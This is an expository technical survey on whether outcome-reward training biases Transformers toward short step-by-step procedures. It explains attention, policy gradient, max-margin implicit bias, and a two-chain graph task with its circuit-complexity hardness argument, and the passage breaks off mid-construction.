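# Implicit bias toward efficient step-by-step algorithms in Transformers trained on multi-step reasoning

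## What implicit bias, step-by-step reasoning and efficiency mean here

Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models. On a problem that takes several steps, such as a calculation or the search for a route, a Transformer can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Often more than one procedure leads to the right answer, and some are much longer than others. Training that checks only the answer does not specify which procedure to use, but the model still learns one of them. An implicit bias is a training method's tendency to reach one solution rather than others that satisfy the training objective equally well. A small body of research examines whether this bias favors short procedures in Transformers.

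A corridor has five rooms in a row, with the exit in the fifth. Three walkers start in the first room, where the only way is forward. One always goes forward and reaches the exit in four moves. Another tosses a fair coin in each later room to choose between forward and back, and takes 16 moves on average. The third goes back two times out of three in those rooms and averages 48. All three reach the exit with probability one, so a judge who learns only whether a walker got out must score them alike. In a corridor of 101 rooms, the direct walker needs 100 moves and the coin-tosser averages 10,000.

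### How a Transformer carries out a procedure

A Transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in the corridor, room numbers. Its central component is the attention layer. For each token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Each position then collects the values of other positions, weighted by how well their keys match its own query. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write this as

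$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. In the corridor, the query of "room 3" could match the key of an entry for the door from 3 to 4, and the value of that entry could raise the score of "4" as the next token. Training adjusts the matrices that produce these vectors.

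A language model generates text one token at a time. From the text so far, $s_{1:l}$, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats:

$$s_{l+1}\sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s_{1:l}),$$

with $\theta$ standing for all the trainable parameters, or weights. The complete sequence from the first generated token to the answer is a rollout, $\tau$, and the tokens before the answer are the chain of thought. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of sequential work per token. A chain of thought gets around this limit, because each new token can build on the results already on the page. For the walkers, it is simply the list of rooms they pass through.

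### What training scores

Imitation training uses example solutions that include the intermediate steps. For a question $q$ and an example with tokens $o_1,\dots,o_T$, it lowers the loss $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$, which makes each token of the example more probable given the question and the tokens before it. The examples therefore determine the length of the procedure. A model that fits its examples perfectly will take direct walks if the examples are direct, and will wander if the examples are coin-toss walks.

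Training with an outcome reward requires no example solutions. The model generates a rollout, and a checker compares its final answer with the correct one. The reward $r(\tau)$ is $1$ if they match and $0$ otherwise. Training maximises the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\, r(\tau)$. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a language model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero in nearly this way on mathematics, code and logic. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed a required format, with tags around the reasoning, but not on the content of the reasoning.

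Nobody can differentiate a checker's verdict with respect to the weights, but the probability of a rollout is differentiable, and policy gradient methods use that. REINFORCE is the basic one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from two facts: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The result is

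$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big(\big(r(\tau)-b\big)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{<t})\Big).$$

The baseline $b$, for example the average reward, reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. Every token of a successful rollout gets the same weight in this sum, including the tokens in detours.

For language models a common variant is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and replaces $r-b$ with

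$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose a group has 16 rollouts, the number DeepSeek-AI used, and 12 are correct. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout gets $+0.58$ and each wrong one $-1.73$. A correct rollout of four steps and a correct rollout of four hundred both get $+0.58$. When most rollouts in a group score the same, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, the group's contribution to the gradient shrinks toward zero. (The original GRPO formula also divides each rollout's term by its length, which affects response length in a way that has nothing to do with the reward.)

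In practice, training updates the weights in finite steps, $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla J$. Proofs usually let the step size $\eta$ shrink to zero, so that the weights follow gradient flow, the differential equation $d\theta/dt=\nabla J(\theta)$, with a minus sign when minimizing a loss. Vardi (2022) notes in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that many results about implicit bias concern gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse. Real runs also have noise from sampled rollouts.

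### Where an implicit bias comes from

A network often has far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data. Explicit regularisation favours some of these settings by adding a term to the training objective, such as a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Implicit bias is the tendency of training to reach some of these settings rather than others when the objective has no such term.

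Implicit bias appears even in a model with two weights, trained with a squared loss to satisfy $w_1+w_2=2$. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation, and the pair that gradient flow reaches depends on where it starts. From $(0,0)$, it changes both weights at the same rate and stops at $(1,1)$. From $(3,0)$, it stops at $(2.5,-0.5)$. Vardi reports that in linear regression generally, gradient flow ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that linear classifiers trained on separable data converge to the direction with the largest margin. Neither loss contains a term for distance or margin, so the bias has to be found by analyzing the training process.

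### Efficiency as a number of steps

One procedure is more efficient than another if it generates fewer steps on average while getting the same expected reward on the same problems. A step is one token in the corridor, but it may fill a sentence in a language model, so the token count there depends on both the number of steps and how wordy each one is.

The condition of equal reward matters because longer responses can also be more accurate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, while its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The increase in length alone doesn't show that training favored a longer procedure over a shorter one that would have worked as well.

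Efficiency in this sense is different from the simplicity of a rule. "Toss a coin at every door" is about as simple as "go forward" but can take many more steps, and in a graph with many branches, finding the shortest route may take a complicated rule. In *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers by imitation to write out paths through a graph. The models tended to produce the shortest path between two points, which the paper called a "simplicity bias". By the definition above, this is a preference for efficient paths, whether or not the network's internal rule is simple. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, by Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), "simple examples" are training problems that need few steps.

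Small weights do not imply few steps either. With every weight at zero, the softmax gives all next tokens equal probability, and the model jumps about at random. A nearly certain forward step needs a large gap between the score of the next room and all other scores. Ran-Milo and colleagues build a one-layer model of a walker in which a single number, $\beta_0$, sets the balance between forward and back. As long as the walker stays on its own chain and is not at the chain's start, it steps forward with probability

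$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_0}}.$$

At $\beta_0=0$ this is the fair coin. At $\beta_0=3$ the walker goes forward about 95% of the time, and at $\beta_0=-3$ about 5%. The values 3 and $-3$ are equally far from zero but give very different walks.

Efficiency here means taking few steps, which can require more computation per token. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study depth-first search, which follows one branch of a graph to a dead end, backs up and tries the next. They prove that a Transformer with $k\ge 3$ layers can check, before each move, whether some branch reaches the target within $1+2^{k-3}$ moves, which is two moves with three layers and nine with six. A deeper network can therefore avoid some dead ends and write fewer tokens, but it does more computation for each one. Ma and Sojoudi caution that the check alone doesn't guarantee a shortest path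 or a better worst case. Step counts are best compared between procedures that run on the same network, because the computation per token then depends little on which procedure the weights encode.

### A test in three parts

Whether training favours efficient procedures becomes a testable question under three conditions.

1. Several procedures are available: the same network can carry out both a short and a long one.
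2. The objective does not separate them: both can earn the same reward, and nothing else in the objective favours the short one.
3. Training reaches the short one, from a start that is not already there.

Attributing efficiency to training requires showing that the network could also implement an inefficient algorithm, because a network that could only move forward would take the direct path however it was trained. Ran-Milo and colleagues show this by constructing explicit weights. One setting of a single-layer Transformer goes straight to the end of a chain, another produces rollouts longer than any chosen bound, and both earn a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

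The training objective can favor short rollouts in several ways. The simplest is an explicit penalty on length. Another is discounting, common elsewhere in reinforcement learning, which multiplies a reward that arrives after $T$ steps by $\gamma^T$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the direct walker's exit would be worth 0.96 and an exit after 16 moves 0.85. Language-model training normally sets $\gamma=1$, as Lambert explains, which removes that preference. A cap on length has a milder effect. DeepSeek-AI cut rollouts off at 32,768 tokens and later at 65,536, and a rollout that hits the cap before its answer cannot receive the accuracy reward. In imitation training, the preference can come from the examples, if whoever collected them chose short solutions.

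The second condition is harder to apply when moves can go wrong, because shorter walks then earn more reward on average. Suppose each move carries a 1% risk of entering a neighbouring corridor with the wrong exit. The direct walker avoids this 96% of the time and the coin-tosser 86%, so one could object that the preference for short walks is part of the objective. But as the risk per move shrinks, both walkers approach full reward, so the maximum of the objective does not single out the direct one. The objective rewards reliability, and shortness improves reliability only while the model still makes mistakes. If there were no risk at all, every walker would always earn 1, the expected gradient would be zero, and training would not change the coin-tosser's behaviour. Any bias toward short procedures under a pure outcome reward therefore has to arise during training, while mistakes still happen.

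Checking whether training has reached an efficient algorithm requires looking at rollouts, because a direct walk and a long one can be equally accurate. Ran-Milo and colleagues require the initial model to have a noticeable chance of jumping to the wrong chain. Otherwise it might start close to a solution, and the question of which solution training selects would be "vacuous". They also give the model a slight initial preference for forward over backward steps, so their result applies to training that starts with some help.

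### Why researchers use graphs

Most of this work uses graph traversal, in which the model moves from point to point along given connections. Khona and colleagues argue that the tasks that benefit most from writing out steps all have this form. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, each arrangement of the disks is a point and each legal move is a connection. With three disks, there are 27 arrangements, and the shortest solution takes seven moves. A proof or a calculation can be described the same way, with intermediate results as points and permitted operations as connections.

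Graphs are practical for the three-part test because the experimenter knows the shortest solution, can label every generated token as a forward step, a backward step or a jump, and can make a problem harder by moving the start further from the goal. Ran-Milo and colleagues use two separate chains and ask where one of them ends, which is about the simplest version that still leaves a choice. General directed graphs add branches, loops and dead ends, which is why Ma and Sojoudi treat path-finding as a proxy for reasoning that involves trial and revision.

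The drawback of using a graph is that its connections are already defined. Khona and colleagues assume that the model performs each step perfectly and can fail only in planning the route, whereas a language model doing algebra can also get a step wrong. Ma and Sojoudi note that real tasks involve soft constraints, chance and nested subgoals, and that large models seem to search by rules of thumb rather than by an exact procedure.

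## Implicit bias in linear classifiers, attention layers and policy gradient

Implicit bias is best understood in linear classifiers, which take no intermediate steps. A linear classifier assigns a data point $x$ to one of two classes according to the sign of $w^\top x$. Researchers have since extended the analysis to attention layers, where it concerns which tokens a Transformer attends to, and to policy gradient in control problems.

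### Linear classifiers

Soudry and colleagues study gradient descent on the logistic loss. They flip the sign of every point in the negative class, so that a correct classifier gives every point $x_n$ a positive score. The loss is then

$$L(w)=\sum_n \log\!\left(1+e^{-w^\top x_n}\right).$$

The data are separable if some vector $w_*$ gives every point a positive score. A small move from any finite $w$ in the direction of $w_*$ raises every score and lowers every term of the loss, so the gradient is never zero. The loss approaches zero only as the length of $w$ goes to infinity. The classifier's answers depend only on the direction of $w$, so the question is which direction $w$ approaches.

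In a small example, a linear classifier should give positive scores to three points: $(0.5, 1.5)$, $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(3, 0)$. The first two come from an illustration by Soudry and colleagues. The horizontal direction $(1,0)$ and the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ both classify all three points correctly, and the loss goes to zero as the weights grow in either direction. The margin is the distance from the nearest point to the line where the score is zero. It is 0.5 for the horizontal direction and 1.41, the largest possible, for the diagonal.

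Gradient descent turns toward the diagonal because points with low scores dominate the gradient. The update weights each point by $1/(1+e^{w^\top x_n})$. At $w=(4,0)$ the scores are 2, 6 and 12, and the weights are 0.119, 0.0025 and 0.000006. The update points along $(0.063, 0.180)$, which is steeper than the diagonal, so it rotates $w$ toward the diagonal. In a run from the origin, all three weights start at 0.5, so the first step goes along $(5,2)$, tilted toward the distant third point. As the scores grow, that point's weight shrinks faster than the other two. Eventually only the points nearest the line, called support vectors, affect the direction.

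Soudry and colleagues prove that, for any separable dataset and any starting point,

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w \|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to } w^\top x_n\ge 1 \text{ for all } n,$$

if the steps are small enough. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector $\hat w$ is the solution of a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose explicit objective is the largest margin. In the example $\hat w=(0.5,0.5)$, so between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 the length of $w$ grows by only about 4.9.

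The weights' direction can also converge very slowly. Its distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks roughly as $1/\log t$, while the loss falls as $1/t$. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, $1/\log t$ only halves, while $1/t$ falls by a factor of a thousand. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional image classifier, which the theorem does not cover. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, with almost no training errors left, the weight norm grew from 20.3 to 27.5 and the validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%.

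Here the starting point's influence fades because the growing term $\hat w\log t$ eventually outweighs it, whereas with a squared loss the starting point affects where training ends. The choice of optimizer still matters. In the experiments of Soudry and colleagues, adding momentum to gradient descent did not change the limit, but Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, ended at a separator with a smaller margin.

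### Attention layers

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, carry this analysis over to attention. They study a single trainable query vector $p$ that reads tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ with keys $k_1,\dots,k_T$. The layer averages the tokens, and a fixed vector $v$ turns the average into a classification score:

$$f(X)=v^\top\sum_t s_t x_t,\qquad s=\text{softmax}(k_1^\top p,\dots,k_T^\top p).$$

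For a correct label $Y=\pm1$, each token has a score $\gamma_t=Y\,v^\top x_t$, which measures how strongly that token alone would support the right answer. An average cannot exceed its largest entry, so the loss is lowest when all the attention weight is on the token with the highest score, called the optimal token. The softmax reaches a weight of exactly one only in the limit of an infinitely long $p$, so $p$ has to grow without bound, and again its direction is what matters.

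A linear classifier separates one class of points from the other. The attention layer separates tokens within each sequence, with the selected token on one side and all the others on the other. If $\alpha_i$ is the selected token in sequence $i$, the corresponding SVM problem is

$$\min_p\|p\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad p^\top(k_{i\alpha_i}-k_{it})\ge 1\ \text{ for all } t\ne\alpha_i \text{ and all } i.$$

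The token that gradient descent selects can depend on where training starts. Suppose a sequence has three tokens: A has key $(0,0)$ and score 0, B has key $(1,0)$ and score 1, and C has key $(-1,1)$ and score 2. From $p=(0,0)$, all three get equal attention, the first step goes along $(-1,1)$, and training eventually selects C. From $p=(5,0)$, B already has 99.3% of the attention, while A has 0.67% and C only 0.0045%. The gradient then depends almost entirely on the contrast between B and A, and it moves $p$ over a hundred times faster along the first coordinate than along the second. As $p$ grows, C's weight shrinks even faster than A's, and training selects B, although C would give a lower loss.

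Tarzanagh and colleagues call a token like B locally optimal, because it scores higher than its nearest competitors in the SVM problem. They prove that gradient descent converges to a locally optimal direction if $p$ starts with a large enough norm and points close enough to that direction. They guarantee that it reaches the global optimum from any start only when there is a single training sequence and all its non-optimal tokens have equal scores.

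A real attention layer has matrices in place of the single vector $p$. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, by Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), treats two ways of training them. If $z_i$ is the token that supplies the query, the constraints become

$$(x_{i\alpha_i}-x_{it})^\top W z_i\ge 1 .$$

When training adjusts $W$ directly, the preferred solution has the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When training instead adjusts a key matrix $K$ and a query matrix $Q$ with $W=KQ^\top$, as in Transformers, the preferred solution has the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. This is because the nuclear norm of $W$ equals the smallest value of $\tfrac12(\|K\|_F^2+\|Q\|_F^2)$ over all factorizations $W=KQ^\top$.

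Minimizing the two norms can lead to different solutions. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has Frobenius norm 1.41 and nuclear norm 2, while for a matrix with singular values 1.6 and 0 both norms are 1.6. The first matrix has the smaller Frobenius norm, but the second has the smaller nuclear norm and lower rank.

The proof behind this contrast concerns the regularization path, the sequence of solutions found by minimizing the loss under a limit on the norm as that limit is gradually raised. This path is an idealized substitute for gradient descent and cannot get stuck at a token like B. For gradient descent on $W$ itself, *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* proves convergence to the best direction if the first step separates the optimal tokens and all later steps preserve a minimum margin. For separate key and query matrices, the evidence from gradient descent is experimental.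 In 500 random problems with five sequences of five tokens each, the share of runs that reached the global solution approached 100% as the dimension of the token vectors increased. Tarzanagh and colleagues conjecture that the poor local directions disappear when the dimension is high enough and some further geometric conditions hold.

All of these results assume that the layer's output is passed to a linear function. With a nonlinear function, the lowest loss may require a mixture of several tokens. The weights then have one part that grows and suppresses the tokens outside the mixture, and a finite part that sets the proportions within it.

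Later papers relax some of the conditions. In *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024) prove convergence to the global solution from any initial direction. They assume that the tokens are nearly orthogonal, the non-optimal tokens in each sequence have equal scores and the initial weights are small. They use normalized gradient descent, which divides each step by the length of the gradient so that progress does not stall as the gradient vanishes. The error in direction then falls as $t^{-3/4}$, much faster than $1/\log t$. When they also train the output vector, their bound returns to $1/\log t$.

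*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) also trains the token embeddings. It proves that if each sequence contains exactly one relevant token and the query vector's direction converges, the limit is a maximum-margin direction. It does not prove that the direction converges.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) finds this kind of growth toward a maximum-margin solution under squared loss too, even though squared loss can have minimizers with finite weights. It studies a small attention model that has to locate a matching item and copy it, and proves that the key-query matrix grows in proportion to $\log t$ under technical assumptions specific to that loss. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) reports a related result. When gradient flow trains the attention scores and the values together, attention concentrates on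 few tokens even if a more even spread could give the same predictions.

In attention layers, too, the optimizer affects which solution training selects. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan) replaces gradient descent with mirror descent, a family of methods that measure the size of a step differently. The selected solution still maximizes a margin, but relative to a different norm.

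### Policy gradient

A classifier trains on fixed data, but under policy gradient the model's own actions determine which situations it learns from, and this changes which solution training reaches.

Policy gradient shares some behavior with classifiers. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language-model agents, analyzes a policy that chooses between two actions in two contexts, each with a different best action. Under gradient flow on the expected reward, with both contexts equally common, the best action's score lead grows like $\log(t/250)$. Reaching a probability of 99.75% for the best action takes more than 16 times as long as reaching 95%. When one context is more common, its best action can dominate in both contexts for a long stretch of training, because the contexts share a parameter.

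That problem has only one best behavior. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, study one with infinitely many. A system has a state $x_h$, such as the position and speed of a machine, and a controller $K$ chooses a control $u_h=Kx_h$ at each step:

$$x_{h+1}=Ax_h+Bu_h=(A+BK)x_h .$$

The objective is to minimize the sum of the squared lengths of the states over $H$ steps, which means bringing the state to zero. In this version of the problem, the objective does not penalize the control, and the control can cancel any state in one step. A controller is optimal for a starting state $x_0$ exactly when $(A+BK)x_0=0$. If the starting states used in training do not span the whole space, infinitely many controllers are optimal on them, and these controllers can behave arbitrarily from starting states outside that span.

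Suppose that the state has two coordinates, that the system swaps them at every step if left alone, and that $B$ is the identity matrix. Training always starts from $(1,0)$. An optimal controller must cancel the swap there, so $K(1,0)^\top=(0,-1)^\top$, but the minimum cost places no condition on its response to $(0,1)$. Training begins with $K=0$. The first run is therefore uncontrolled and alternates between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With runs of 18 steps and the step size that Razin and colleagues use in their proof, a single update gives

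$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.9\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This controller is optimal from $(1,0)$, so training stops. It also cancels 90% of the state from $(0,1)$, even though no run started there. With two-step runs, it cancels 50%. If the uncontrolled system instead leaves the state unchanged, no run from $(1,0)$ visits $(0,1)$, and the learned controller does nothing there.

Which optimal controller training finds therefore depends on exploration, meaning the range of states that the training runs pass through. Razin and colleagues prove that the rows of every gradient are linear combinations of visited states, so a controller that starts at zero can never learn a response to a direction orthogonal to all of them.

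This differs from linear regression, where gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm. In the swapping example, the optimal controller with the smallest norm ignores $(0,1)$ and has a squared norm of 1, but policy gradient reaches one with a squared norm of 1.81. Razin and colleagues don't rule out that some other measure of complexity would explain which controller policy gradient reaches.

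For random systems, their theorem covers only the first update, and the permitted step size shrinks extremely fast as $H$ grows. In their experiments on five-dimensional problems, controllers did not generalize at all in the system that leaves the state unchanged, but generalized substantially in shifting and random systems. They also trained neural networks to stabilize a simulated pendulum and a quadcopter. Both devices fell at the start of training, so the runs covered states below the starting positions. The trained networks then performed almost perfectly from lower starting positions not used in training. In all these experiments, the gradient came from differentiating the known equations of the system, whereas REINFORCE has to estimate it from sampled rollouts.

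### From margins to reasoning steps

A model that writes a chain of thought also chooses each token through a softmax, so the gradient shrinks as a step becomes reliable. The solution that training reaches can depend on the starting point, as it does for the attention layer that settles on token B, and on the situations that the training rollouts pass through, as it does in control problems.

In the attention theorems, the label and the fixed output vector determine before training which token is best. An outcome reward does not rank individual steps in this way, so the theorems do not transfer directly. In the corridor, a step back does a walker little harm if the later steps are sure to lead forward to the exit, and more harm if each later step risks a jump into the wrong corridor. The value of a step depends on the rest of the rollout, which the same weights generate, so that value changes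 as the weights are trained.

Margin and norm also carry no information about the number of steps. The walkers with forward-back balance $\beta_0=3$ and $\beta_0=-3$ have the same margin and norm, but in the five-room corridor the first needs about 4.3 moves on average and the second about 18,000. A theorem that training leads to sharp selection or small weights would therefore be consistent with either walker.

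Reward-based training can also be biased toward less decisive behavior. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2022), cited by Razin and colleagues, found a tendency toward high-entropy solutions, which spread probability over several actions. In a corridor without risk, where every walker earns full reward, this kind of bias would favor the coin-tosser over the direct walker.

A bias toward few steps therefore has to be proved separately, and Ran-Milo and colleagues prove it by tracking the probabilities of forward steps, backward steps and jumps during training. Their model also lacks the softmax attention that the token-selection theorems rely on. Its attention is linear, and its only softmax is at the output, where the model chooses the next vertex.

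## The two-chain task and the procedures that solve it

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove their result for a task that has one obvious solution and many worse ones. The input lists, in no particular order, the edges of two separate one-way chains and then gives a starting vertex. The model earns the reward only if it names the last vertex of the chain that contains the starting vertex.

### One problem with ten vertices

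Each problem has $2n$ numbered vertices, which are split at random into two chains of $n$ vertices. The order within each chain is also random, so a vertex's number doesn't indicate where it is. Each edge is a single token, such as $(9,4)$ for the edge from 9 to 4, and each vertex is also a token. The edges can come in any order because the model has no information about token positions. The starting vertex comes last so that the model can continue from it.

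For $n=5$, the two chains might be

$$7\to 2\to 9\to 4\to 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3\to 10\to 6\to 8\to 5,$$

with 2 as the starting vertex. The prompt is then, for example,

$$(9,4)\;\;(3,10)\;\;(8,5)\;\;(7,2)\;\;(6,8)\;\;(4,1)\;\;(2,9)\;\;(10,6)\;\;2.$$

Generation stops automatically when the model outputs a chain end, vertex 1 or 5, so the model doesn't have to detect the end itself. The reward is 1 for ending at vertex 1 and 0 for ending at vertex 5.

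A forward step follows an edge in its own direction, a backward step goes against it, and a switch step moves to the other chain. Some possible rollouts are:

| Generated tokens | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 1 | three forward | 1 |
| 7, 2, 9, 4, 1 | one backward, four forward | 1 |
| 9, 8, 4, 1 | forward, switch, switch, forward | 1 |
| 9, 6, 8, 5 | forward, switch, forward, forward | 0 |
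| 1 | a jump along the chain | 1 |

The first rollout is a direct traversal, which follows the edges forward one vertex at a time to the end of the chain. From position $k$, this takes $n-k$ steps. The last rollout is a lucky guess. A model that picked one of the two ends at random would score 0.5 on average.

### Why one step is not enough

If a model could reliably name the end at once, the task would say little about reasoning. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that no Transformer of fixed depth can do this for all chain lengths and starting positions, provided a well-known conjecture about circuits is true. (If the start is always next to the end, one step is of course enough.)

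The conjecture is that some functions in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, although every function in TC⁰ is in NC¹. TC⁰ contains the functions that logic circuits of constant depth can compute, where depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input length. NC¹ circuits can have depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate has a bounded number of inputs, typically two.

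A Transformer that answers in one step computes a TC⁰ function, if its size is polynomial and each number in it has a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. Adding, multiplying or exponentiating such numbers takes a constant number of gate layers, and the circuit can process all positions in parallel. It remains to show that the two-chain task is too hard for TC⁰, which takes three reductions:

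1. The word problem on $S_5$, the group of the 120 permutations of five objects, asks whether a list of permutations, applied in order, returns the objects to their original arrangement. It is NC¹-complete, meaning that very shallow circuits can translate any NC¹ problem into it.
2. A program can solve this word problem with a logarithmic amount of memory, since it needs to remember only the current arrangement and its place in the list. Path reachability on a single directed line, which asks whether vertex $t$ lies ahead of vertex $s$, is complete for problems of this kind. Shallow circuits can therefore translate the word problem into path reachability.
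3. To turn path reachability into the two-chain task, make two copies of the line and cross them over just after $t$.

For the line $1\to2\to3\to4\to5$ with $t=3$, the third reduction gives the chains

$$1\to2\to3\to4'\to5'\qquad\text{and}\qquad1'\to2'\to3'\to4\to5.$$

A walk from 2 passes through 3, crosses into the other copy and ends at $5'$. A walk from 4 never crosses and ends at 5. The endpoint therefore shows whether $t$ was still ahead at the start of the walk. So if a one-step model solved every two-chain problem, an NC¹-complete problem would be in TC⁰, and the two classes would be equal.

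The same argument rules out any constant number of intermediate tokens. The example's vocabulary of 110 tokens allows about 1.3 million sequences of three tokens. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have produced. For a fixed number of intermediate tokens, the number of sequences grows only polynomially with $n$, so the circuit stays within TC⁰. The number of steps must therefore grow with the chain length, although the argument doesn't show that it must grow as fast as in direct traversal.

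The conjecture was still open in late 2026. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what Transformers can do without their chain of thought, lists it as its only unproved assumption. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a different separation, described in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). That proof concerns circuits that build polynomials by addition and multiplication and does not settle whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

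Even if the conjecture holds, the proved gap in reward is tiny. The proof establishes only that a one-step model fails on at least one problem, where it gives the correct answer a probability of at most one half. If all starting positions are equally likely, there are $(2n)!\,(n-1)$ equally likely problems, ignoring the order of the edges. The expected reward of a one-step answer is then at most

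$$1-\frac{1}{(2n)!\cdot 2(n-1)}.$$

For $n=5$ the formula gives a gap of one in 29 million, and for $n=10$ about one in $4\times10^{19}$, which is too small for any experiment to detect.

He and colleagues examine how often one-step models fail on word problems, which ask for the product of a random list of group elements. Assuming a slightly stronger form of the same conjecture, they show that for $A_5$, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, no constant-depth circuit does noticeably better than guessing, which succeeds one time in 60. If nearly all lists contain at most three elements other than the identity, however, a shallow circuit is almost always right, even though it still fails on the hardest lists.

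Their proof turns a given list into many random ones, runs the circuit on each and combines the answers. A similar argument seems to work for the two chains, because renaming the vertices at random turns any problem into a random problem with the same starting position. If a one-step model were right noticeably more than half the time from every starting position, a constant-depth circuit could solve every problem by renaming the vertices many times and taking a majority vote of the model's answers. Under the conjecture, there must therefore be chain lengths and starting positions at which a one-step model is right hardly more than half the time. With uniformly chosen positions, the model would lose roughly $1/(2(n-1))$ of the reward, far more than the proved gap.

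He and colleagues also trained small Transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 elements. The models solved the $A_5$ problem at all lengths when they wrote down the running product after every element. When the researchers varied the number of intermediate steps, only models that wrote one step per element solved the task.

### Direct traversal with one layer

With intermediate steps, a single attention layer can solve the two-chain task. When the last token is a vertex $v$, the layer gives each token $k$ in the vocabulary the score

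$$o_k=\sum_{(u,w)}A_{v,(u,w)}\,V_{(u,w),k},$$

where the sum runs over the edges in the prompt. The attention matrix $A$ combines the roles of query and key, and $V$ is the value matrix. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. This is the linear-attention version. Vertex tokens have zero value, so as long as the model generates only vertices, its next step depends on the current vertex and not on the steps before it.

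Suppose the current vertex is 2. Of the eight edges in the example, only two touch it: $(2,9)$ leaves it and $(7,2)$ enters it. Let the attention entry be $a$ for the leaving edge, $b$ for the entering edge and zero for the others. Let the value entry of every edge be $x$ at its source and $y$ at its target. The scores are then

- $ay$ for vertex 9, the forward neighbor
- $bx$ for vertex 7, the backward neighbor
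- $ax+by$ for vertex 2 itself
- 0 for every other token.

For direct traversal, Ran-Milo and colleagues set $a=n$, $b=0$, $x=0$ and $y=n^{\xi}$, where $\xi$ is a positive integer that sets the numerical precision. The layer uses only the edge leaving the current vertex and raises only the score of that edge's target. For $n=5$ and $\xi=1$, vertex 9 gets a score of 25 and the other 109 tokens get 0. The softmax then gives vertex 9 all but about 1.5 billionths of the probability. At vertex 9 the same weights select vertex 4, and at vertex 4 they select vertex 1. The weights don't depend on these chains, so they work for every arrangement of the ten vertices.

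The construction also works with softmax attention, where the entries are the same but the scores are smaller. For both kinds of attention, the expected reward falls short of 1 by at most

$$n\,(4n^2+2n-1)\,e^{-n^{\xi}/2}.$$

With $n=5$ and $\xi=2$ this is 0.2%. For chains of at least 11 vertices, the same precision makes the shortfall smaller than the tiny gap proved for one-step answers. So at any such length where a one-step Transformer fails on some problem, the one-layer step-by-step model gets strictly more reward, however many layers the one-step model has.

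### A long walk with almost the same reward

The second construction uses both edges. It sets $x=1$, $y=-1$, and the attention entries $a=-m$ and $b=m-\beta_0$, for a large number $m$. The two minus signs cancel for the forward neighbor, which gets a score of $m$. The backward neighbor gets $m-\beta_0$, and the current vertex gets $\beta_0-2m$, so the model almost never stays there. The forward score minus the backward score is $\beta_0$, the forward-back balance of the corridor walkers, so a negative $\beta_0$ makes the model more likely to step backward than forward.

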